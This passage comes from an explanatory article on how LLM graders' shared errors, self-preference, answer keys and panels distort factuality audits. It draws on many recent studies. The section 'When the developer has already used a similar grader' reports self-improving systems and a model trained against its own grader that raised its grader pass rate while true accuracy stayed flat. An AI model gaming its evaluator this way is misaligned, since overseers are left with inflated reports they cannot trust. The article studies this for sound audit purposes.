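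The problem comes from answers that changed between versions. Suppose A differs from its predecessor only in correcting falsehoods on 3% of the questions, and the grader still marks all of those falsehoods as true. A is then 3 points more accurate than its predecessor, but the audit scores it as 3 points less accurate. This is especially likely when the grader is about as old as the predecessor, since both may have been trained on the same outdated pages.

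A rival company's model may share more of A's errors than one would expect. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, more than twice the effect of sharing a company. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

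The subtraction, though, depends on how much each system has in common with the grader. If the grader comes from A's developer and B from a rival, A probably shares more of the grader's falsehoods. Kim and colleagues found that several graders substantially overrated models from their own provider. A grader from a third company avoids this obvious imbalance but may still share more errors with one of the two systems. The marks alone cannot reveal this, because measuring w, s and c requires knowing which answers are correct.

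### When the developer has already used a similar grader

A comparison with a predecessor can also go wrong because of how A was improved. Developers often use model graders to decide which version of a system to keep, and a version may win because its answers suit the grader. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses this problem for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. A development grader decides which changes the system keeps, and an audit grader later compares the final system with the initial one. The audited gain is therefore a paired difference, with the initial system as B.

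Let b be the development grader's bias for a system. Chen and colleagues assume that the audit grader's error is λ × b plus an unrelated part that averages zero for every system. The coefficient λ is 0 if the audit grader has none of the development grader's bias and 1 if the auditor uses the same grader in the same way. Subtracting the initial system's score from the final one removes the unrelated part on average, which leaves

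audited gain − true gain = λ × (b for the final system − b for the initial system)

Selection tends to make the bracket positive. It keeps any change that raises the development grader's score, whether the change made the answers truer or only moved them closer to the grader's own errors. If λ is not negative and every accepted change raises b by at least δ, the audit overstates the gain by at least λ × δ × the expected number of accepted changes. For example, with λ = 0.4, δ = 0.5 points and 20 accepted changes, the overstatement is at least 4 points. In the shared-error formula, selection raises sA − cA and leaves the predecessor's value unchanged.

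Using an audit grader from another company does not make λ zero. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own grader. The share of answers the grader passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that exactly matched a hidden key stayed at 0.20. Graders from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the same wrong answers.

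They also give an example in which changing the panel changed the conclusion. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system that improves its own graders as well as its answers. It beat a human-engineered baseline when the panel that scored its proofs included its own grader, but only matched the baseline (4.03 against 4.08) when that grader was removed.

An auditor can estimate λ only with a grader whose errors are unrelated to b, such as a program that checks the answer, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. The result also depends on a simple linear model of how graders share bias, which Chen and colleagues use to explain what an audit can fail to detect. They do not estimate λ for any real audit. In practice, a factuality auditor needs to know whether the developer trained or selected the assistant with a grader like the auditor's, but outsiders may not know this.

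### How many labels a weak grader can save

Prediction-powered inference is one method that can use labelled answers to remove the bias that subtraction leaves. The auditor has the grader mark a large number of a system's answers and has people label a small random sample. The auditor then subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled sample from its average mark on the rest. If the grader accepts 72% of A's answers and its marks on the labelled ones are 8 points too high on average, the corrected accuracy is 64%. This works whatever falsehoods the grader shares with A, because the labelled sample measures w × (s − c) directly. B needs its own labelled sample, since the grader's bias on B's answers may differ.

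The grader is useful here only if it reduces the number of labels the auditor needs. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's marks and the true ones. However many answers the grader marks, a labelled sample can be worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times its actual size. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the auditor samples at random and uses only the marks.

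Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's accuracy is at least 0.5 but no higher than the true accuracy of the system it marks. Such a grader can at best halve the number of labels needed.

A system that is right 90% of the time illustrates the condition. An auditor who marked every answer correct without reading it would also be right 90% of the time, but would learn nothing about which answers are wrong. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is right on 88% of this system's answers. Its marks contain some information, but only enough to make each label worth 1.32 labels without the grader. To estimate the system's accuracy to within 2 points, the auditor would need about 860 labels without the grader and 660 with it. No grader that is right on 90% of the answers or fewer could reduce the number below about 430.

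High agreement with the truth does not make a grader useful. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of its answers at random. The grader is right on about 90% of the answers and has no bias, but its marks do not reduce the number of labels the auditor needs. The auditor cannot simply rely on the grader being unbiased, because checking for bias requires labels.

In experiments on MMLU with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as graders, the value of a label stayed below two, often well below, except when these models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the grader gave to each answer helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the value slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

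The limit is looser when marking an answer is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes half as many mistakes in marking as the system makes in answering, one label combined with the grader's marks can be worth up to four labels alone. An answer key or good sources could give a grader this advantage, but a closed-book grader has to know the facts the system is trying to recall.

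The theorem also doesn't cover how well the correction works with only a handful of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites work by Eyre and Madras, who found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ignoring the grader when labels are very scarce. The paper's software, evalstats, requires at least 15 labelled answers before it reports results from a model grader. In simulations with no true difference, ordinary tests on the uncorrected marks produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept their error rate at the intended level even when several grader biases acted together.

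## Experiments on how a grader's own knowledge affects its verdicts

Human labels can correct a grader's marks and reveal where its errors come from. Several experiments have checked graders' verdicts while varying the grader's knowledge or the contents of its prompt. Closed-book graders did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving graders an answer key or source documents helped a lot, but some overrode a key that contradicted what they had learned in training.

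### Questions the grader cannot answer itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions that it gets wrong. They used 160 business and finance questions, which financial professionals wrote for the study, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test set. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each of the 1,200 answers three times, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict, then used five of the six models as graders. They revised the paper in 2026, but all the models date from 2024.

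They measured agreement between graders and experts with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader and the experts each accept half the answers, they will agree on 50% by chance. Agreement on 80% then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader:

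| Format and key | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grading, no key | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Separate grading, its own answer as key | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Separate grading, human key | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Side-by-side grading, no key | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Side-by-side grading, its own answer as key | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Side-by-side grading, human key | 0.92 | 0.83 |

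The paper highlights a fall in kappa from 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o had its own answer as the key in both cases, so this fall doesn't measure the effect of removing the key. With no key, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.30.

For an audit that marks each answer alone, the relevant result is the fall in GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.16. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.13, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.48 to 0.03. These comparisons are not exact, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct but only 0.59 when 90% are. Comparing conditions on the same questions avoids this problem. On the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, a human-written answer key raised its kappa from 0.16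 to 0.81.

A grader that relied only on its own false beliefs would have a kappa of zero or less on these questions, because it would reject every correct answer. The five graders had kappas of 0.03 to 0.18 when they worked without an answer key, so they seem to have recognised a few correct answers that they had failed to produce. Many of the questions also require a calculation, so a grader may have got them wrong through poor reasoning rather than false beliefs.

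Graders do better with a correct key, even one written by a model, but worse with a false key than with none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' pooled kappa was 0.69 with human keys, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own expert-verified answers as keys, and 0.46 without a key. It fell to 0.21 with human keys edited to give a false answer, mostly because graders rejected correct answers. Many test sets come with model-written keys, which can contain errors. Of the 40 keys GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

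The graders also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was largest when they had no answer key or used their own answer as the key. A human key reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

### Graders that override the key

Krumdick and colleagues noticed that graders sometimes accepted a correct answer that contradicted a false key. This is helpful, but it also means that a grader with a key may still rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this on about 3,450 questions from four public sets by replacing each key with a false one. Some false keys were random answers of the same type. For example, for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the key "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell". Others were plausible answers that GPT-5 made up.

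GPT-4o wrote one sentence to match the true key and one to match the false key. Thirteen graders then marked both sentences against both keys, using the SimpleQA instructions. A grader that follows the key should accept "Bing Russell" when that is the key, however absurd it looks. With the true keys, most graders marked well over 90% of the sentences as the key required. The table shows how many percentage points some of them lost when the key was false, on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that mostly ask "who" (PopQA):

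| Grader | SciQ, random key | SciQ, plausible key | PopQA, random key | PopQA, plausible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | none |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The results with plausible keys are more relevant to an audit, because real keys are rarely absurd. With plausible keys, GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the science questions.

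Graders failed in different ways. With random false keys on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the sentences that matched the key, but also rejected 86% of the true ones. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 77% of the true sentences even though the key contradicted them, as a closed-book grader would.

Stronger graders are not always more likely to override the key. Within the Qwen families, some larger models followed a false key less faithfully than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost far less than the standard one. Changing the prompt helped less than changing the model. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced its loss on SciQ with random keys from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised that loss to 66.2 points, although the same prompt reduced the loss with plausible keys.

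The graders resisted false keys most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly. They also resisted a famous person's name more than an obscure person's. If this carries over to true keys, a grader would more readily accept a key that names Orsund's new mayor than one that names Holt, rather than the famous Tessen, as the bridge's designer.

An auditor worries about the opposite case, in which the key is true and the grader's belief is false. One part of the study comes close to testing this. It took the questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original key (for GPT-4o, 327 of 1,000 questions from NQ-Open) and compared grading against the original key with grading against the grader's own answer. Accuracy was almost the same. The paper concludes that graders follow a key they agree with, but the result also implies that they followed the original key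 about equally well despite having answered differently. This is encouraging, though some of those answers may have been guesses, which a grader would give up more easily than a legend repeated thousands of times in its training data.

A key therefore probably removes most, but perhaps not all, of the effect of training overlap. Suppose a grader ignores a true key on a share v of its blind spots and marks by its own belief instead. The shared-error term is then v times as large as without a key. In the earlier example, shared errors moved A's lead by ten points in the wrong direction, so a v of 0.1 would leave an error of one point. No study has measured v for a real audit.

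### Keys that leave out correct answers

Even a grader that follows the key perfectly will make mistakes if the key is incomplete. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact matching against the key rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Looser matching, which only required the answer to contain the key, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

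Model graders cope better with paraphrases but can't tell from the key alone what it leaves out. Feng and colleagues found 26 correct answers that the key-based labels in the EVOUNA collection marked as wrong. Model graders with only the key gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. Graders that also had retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers had used these answers to develop their own grader, FactForm, so they then tested it on 998 fresh answers, of which people labelled 400:

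| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three model graders with only the key | 16.1% to 19.8% | 2.7% to 7.1% |
| FactForm, with retrieved facts | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The percentages are average scores because some graders can give partial credit. All four graders ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the model cannot explain the difference. The retrieved facts may not explain all of it, because FactForm also makes the model fill in a fixed form. Youden's J is about 0.85 for FactForm and 0.78 for the best of the other graders. If error rates were the same for both systems being compared, FactForm would therefore shrink the measured lead of one over the other slightly less.

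But an incomplete key may penalise one system more than the other. Suppose people in Orsund call the same square Market Square or Fish Square, and the key lists only Market Square. A system that answers Fish Square loses the point, though both names are correct. An outdated key would likewise penalise a system that names the new mayor.

Feng and colleagues show that such errors can reverse a comparison. They used the Brier score to compare rules for stating a model's confidence in each answer. The score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the answer's mark of 1 or 0, so lower is better. On 141 pilot answers, the rules chosen with exact-match marks appeared 0.239 points better than the model's raw confidence under those marks, but were 0.103 points worse under human labels. On new questions, they were only 0.017 points worse under human labels, and the confidence interval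 included zero.

The reversal happened because exact matching rejected many correct answers, which favored rules that gave those answers low confidence. Each grading error shifted the comparison in proportion to the difference between the two rules' confidence in that answer.

### Source documents in place of a key

Source documents also help graders when there is no answer key. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, three graders checked 1,100 claims, first alone and then with the document each claim was meant to be based on. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. If a grader had the same error rates on both systems being compared, a true lead of ten points would appear as less than two points without the document and nearly six with it.

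A better grader did not make up for the missing document. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet without the document the three graders' balanced accuracies were within 0.022 of one another. In one example from a related test, an assistant told a user that the three passages it had read did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. A grader missed the error in all three attempts without the passages but found it when given them.

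The example also shows why these figures may overstate the problem for a factuality audit. The graders had to check claims against a particular document, whose contents they could not know from training. A factuality audit checks claims about the world, where a grader's training can help. The study comes from a company, Hosho, and only 32 of its 81 tested predictions met the thresholds set beforehand. But the benefit of the document appeared with all three graders and in all eleven data sets that supplied the claims.

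Other material in the prompt can cancel the benefit. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary to the prompt lowered this to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. Many different summaries of an article can be correct, so the grader probably treated true details as errors when the human summary left them out. An answer key did help on questions with a single correct answer. An auditor who asks for a paragraph about Orsund should therefore be wary of giving the grader a single reference paragraph as the key.

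As a closed-book grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 20% of correct answers when the prompt contained only the answer and 54% when it also contained the question. The study suggests that the question led the grader to form its own answer and reject anything different. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in their wording.

A grader without evidence can also abstain if the instructions allow it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had the small model Llama 3.1 8B check 500 claims. The model chose "not enough evidence" for 47% of them when it relied on its training and for 2.4% when a search supplied evidence. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 31.2% of the claims. An auditor who counts the grader's abstentions as wrong answers will penalise correct answers to obscure questions, and the system that gives more of them will lose more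 points.

### High agreement on short answers

Graders disagree much less when answers are short and each question has only one correct answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded 4,160 such answers against the same answer key and gave the same mark to 98.2% of them. The questions came from Wikipedia, and an automatic check had removed those with several possible answers. Graders could mark an answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other, and most disagreements involved the last two. In one example, GPT-5 marked an answer wrong, apparently because the answer said a physicist had "discovered" a circuit when the question asked who had "developed" it.

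This is good evidence that the choice between these two graders hardly matters for such questions, but it doesn't show that either grader is accurate. Two graders that are each right on 95% of answers agree on 90.5% of right-or-wrong marks if their errors are unrelated, and on 100% if they always err on the same answers. When the two disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so an agreement of 98.2% means that one of the graders errs on at least 0.9% of answers, but it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

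Calderon and colleagues gave both graders the same key and instructions, so a mistake in the key or instructions could lead both graders to the same wrong mark. The graders may also share false beliefs, and Calderon and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally used outside knowledge when grading, even though it had the key. The human check in *Why Don't You Know?* found similarly high agreement, but it could not reveal errors in the key either.

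Calderon and colleagues' results point to the same gap between checking a fact and supplying it that Davidson and colleagues found. Given the text that normally precedes a fact on Wikipedia, the strongest models could complete 95–98% of the facts. But without time to reason, the same models could not consistently answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. When they could not produce an answer unaided, they often recognised it in a multiple-choice question. The share of questions that a closed-book grader answers wrongly may therefore overstate the share of facts it cannot check.

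### Which errors pairing can remove

If both systems give the same answer in the same words, the grader's errors cancel on average, whether they come from a false belief, a faulty answer key or a missing source.

Even when two systems give different answers, some causes of grading error affect both alike, such as whether the grader knows the subject and whether it has a source to consult. These depend on the question and determine how well the grader can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the resulting error rates are the same for both systems, they reduce the better system's measured lead but do not reverse it.

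The measured lead shrinks most on questions the grader knows least about. Suppose J is 0.6 on 700 questions the grader can answer and 0.1 on 300 it can't, and system A leads system B by 5 points on the first group and 20 on the second. The true lead is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 points, but the measured lead is 0.7 × 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 2.7. Dividing by the average J of 0.45 raises it to only 6 points. The audit mostly compares the systems on what the grader knows, so it undervalues an assistant whose main advantage is knowing more than the grader.

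Other error rates depend on the answer being graded. A grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself, and more likely to reject a correct answer if the key lists only a different version of it. Pairing removes these errors only to the extent that both systems' answers trigger them equally often.

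## Measurements of errors that language models share

How much of a grader's error pairing removes depends on how often models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues measured this with stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's and 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option:

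| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | Same wrong option if chosen at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have nine wrong options, while HELM's have three.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. Even people who had learned nothing in common would favour some of them. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore can't all come from falsehoods that the models learned from the same text.

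Comparing models with each other avoids this problem. On Hugging Face, two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. The increase was 6.6 points for models from the same company. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, especially with other accurate models. Together, the characteristics that Kim and colleagues recorded explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. An auditor can't reliably predict from public facts which models share mistakes.

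### How shared errors compress a comparison

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, weaker models scored too high and stronger ones too low. This brings the scores closer together even if no system is especially similar to the grader. Suppose a grader that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions marks system A, which is right on 900, and system B, which is right on 700. Whenever a system and the grader are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM:

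| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the grader is right | 780 | 660 | 120 |
| Correct answers where the grader is wrong | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that match the grader's | 48 | 96 | −48 |
| All answers that the grader accepts | 828 | 756 | 72 |

The grader's errors shrink A's true lead from 20 points to 7.2. The grader rejects 80 more correct answers from A than from B, and it accepts 48 more wrong answers from B than from A.

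The comparison also favours one system if it repeats the grader's mistakes more often than the other does. Suppose the grader is again wrong on 20% of the questions, and two equally accurate systems are each wrong on 60% of those. Each extra percentage point in the rate at which one system matches the grader's answer when both are wrong then shifts the difference by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points in that system's favour. The 6.6-point company effect on Hugging Face would shift it by only 0.8 points.

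Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers much more often than average. On HELM, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B did so 97% of the time, probably because one is based on the other. If one graded the other against a system that shared the grader's wrong answers at the average rate of 60%, the 37-point difference would give the related model an advantage of 4.4 points. Kim and colleagues recommend using verified answers to measure the error for each combination of grader and model.

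### Similar models get higher marks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. Their similarity measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is designed not to rise simply because models are more accurate. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance term is calculated from the models' accuracies. Observed agreement is the average probability that both models pick the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. For two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

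Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Their marks correlated strongly with each model's similarity to the grader (0.84 on average). Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable graders. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

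In one case the grader, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, reversed the order of two models. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. When the questions came with answer options, the small Qwen model had been right on 41% of them and the Llama model on 51%. The small Qwen model thus went from ten points behind to four points ahead. The two formats differ, so shared errors may not account for the full 14 points, but the shared-error formula predicts this kind of reversal.

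Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding. This suggests that an auditor who picks a leading model from a third company as the grader may gain little independence.

However, mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. Two models that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong, and their "wrong" answers would always match. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. To count the falsehoods two strong models share, an auditor therefore has to check the key on the questions both seem to get wrong.

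### Preferring one's own answer

A grader may accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own writing or because it has learned the falsehood behind the answer. An auditor can avoid the first problem by using a grader other than A or B, but the second remains if the new grader has learned the same falsehood.

Studies of self-preference often show a grader its own answer next to another model's and count how often it wrongly picks its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that replaces the grader's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and has the grader choose again. Because neither answer in the second comparison is the grader's own, only the drop in its preference for the wrong answer counts as self-preference.

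They reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 queries. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. On a mathematics test, Qwen 2.5 72B's measured preference for its own wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 30.6% to −5.1%, so it picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often than its own. Reductions of more than 100%, like this one, raise the 89.6% average, so it is not a share of a fixed total.

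The reduction was smaller on some factual questions. It was 98.8% on the mathematics test but 67.6% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, seven of eleven models still significantly preferred their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that style may be responsible.

The 89.6% also does not separate shared false beliefs from a general inability to tell which answer is right, because the control treats a substitute answer that repeats the grader's false answer the same as one that differs from it. The general inability shrinks a measured lead, while a false belief that the grader shares with only one system can reverse it. Krumdick and colleagues' finding that graders accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' is similarly ambiguous, because a grader's own answer usually matches what it believes.

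### Whether several graders help

If graders made unrelated errors, averaging their marks would cancel most of them. Correlated errors reduce this benefit, just as groups of related questions reduce the information in an audit. The same variance factor applies, so k graders with equally variable errors are only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

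Two studies applied this formula to panels of model graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had graders choose the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts, and they also tested leading commercial models:

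| Panel | Graders | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

The formula reproduces these values, giving 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 and 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5. Its result cannot exceed 1 divided by the mean correlation, so with a correlation of 0.391, a thousand graders would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

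In Kohli's main test, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single grader on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the graders by their accuracy barely helped.

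Some of these items are ambiguous, which could make the graders' errors look more alike than they are. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

Choosing graders from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in either study. In Kohli's panel, the two most correlated graders were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than the vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%). Adding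 graders with more independent errors is of limited use if they also make many more errors.

Ignoring shared errors can also change the conclusion of a significance test. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the graders preferred one side. They first treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations and then treated each pair as one observation. In the Focus category, 28% of draws were significant only when each vote counted as a separate observation. The figure was 22% for factuality and at most 2% for mathematics and following precise instructions.

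One side consisted of the responses labelled better, so there was a real difference to find, and these percentages are not rates of false conclusions. Counting votes separately mainly overstated the certainty. The same mistake would produce false positives in an audit of two equally accurate systems. An auditor can avoid it by averaging the graders' marks on each question before calculating the paired standard error.

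The factuality figure also depends on labels from RewardBench 2, a public test of graders. Kohli chose an older version of the test because agreement between models had determined some of the labels in the newer one, including those for factuality. Random label errors hardly changed Hossain and colleagues' estimates, but errors that follow models' shared beliefs might have a larger effect.

In a factuality audit, the effective number shows how much a panel reduces random error, but it does not measure bias. If all nine graders believe the legend about Tessen, the panel's paired difference is as wrong as a single grader's. A panel reduces this bias only if some of its graders know the legend is false.

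### A grader built differently

An auditor could use a different type of grader instead of adding similar ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They compared both with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tasks that people had already graded, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

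Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 most confident verdicts on which Jev disagreed with the human label. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. The expected rate accounts for each grader's general tendency to mark high or low. For the Decider's 84 most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

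These verdicts placed answers on a scale, where the correct level is often debatable. Several people rated 72 of the 84 items in Jev's sample, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The human raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the graders' instructions. Some of the repeated errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the instructions.

The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests. It is a retrained version of the language model Qwen 3.8 27B, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model closely related to Luna, to label some of the training data. TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on. The experiment shows that graders can share errors even when their output formats differ, but it did not test a grader with a truly separate source of knowledge.

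### Where the shared errors come from

Most of these measurements use multiple-choice or classification tasks, which allow few different wrong answers. Two graders that both choose the worse of two responses, for example, have necessarily made the same error. On an open-ended question, such as when an obscure church was built, two assistants can give different wrong years, and a grader whose own answer is a third year will reject both. The 60% from HELM therefore does not apply to an audit with open-ended questions. Models should often give the same wrong answer when many sources repeat a legend, and rarely when they have to guess a fact.

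Models can also give the same multiple-choice answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended largely on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between strong models. An auditor can still easily rule it out by rotating the options.

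Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that when two models sorted documents into categories, an average of 52% of their errors fell on the same documents, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. According to the paper, similar training data and procedures are probably the reason, but such an overlap could also arise because some documents are hard to classify.

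*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It lists shared training text as one of several possible explanations. Errors can be highly correlated without a shared false belief, because two forecasters who always answered 50% would make identical errors on every question.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models on facts closer to those that an audit covers. It asked models from four companies about 300 writing systems and collected 12,000 answers. The models tended to make the same errors, attributing some features to scripts too often and others too rarely. The paper attributes these shared errors to web text, because the models have different designs and developers but they all learned from the web. This argument by elimination does not identify which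 pages caused the errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that fitting a model to the distribution of its training text is enough to produce certain errors, even in well-trained models, and that a particular architecture may add others. Models fitted to similar text might therefore be expected to make similar errors, though the argument does not establish how many.

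Tracing a shared error to its source requires finding the text that makes the false answer more likely and showing that several models give that answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) does the first of these for a SimpleQA question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model wrongly named the Association for Computing Machinery. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely two terms are associated in text, "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with this answer and 0.0099 with the correct one. The model may have given the society more closely associated with her profession. Other models that learned the same association could make the same mistake even if their training text contained no false statement about her, so searching that text for the false claim would miss such errors.

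## Experiments that check a measured difference against a trusted one

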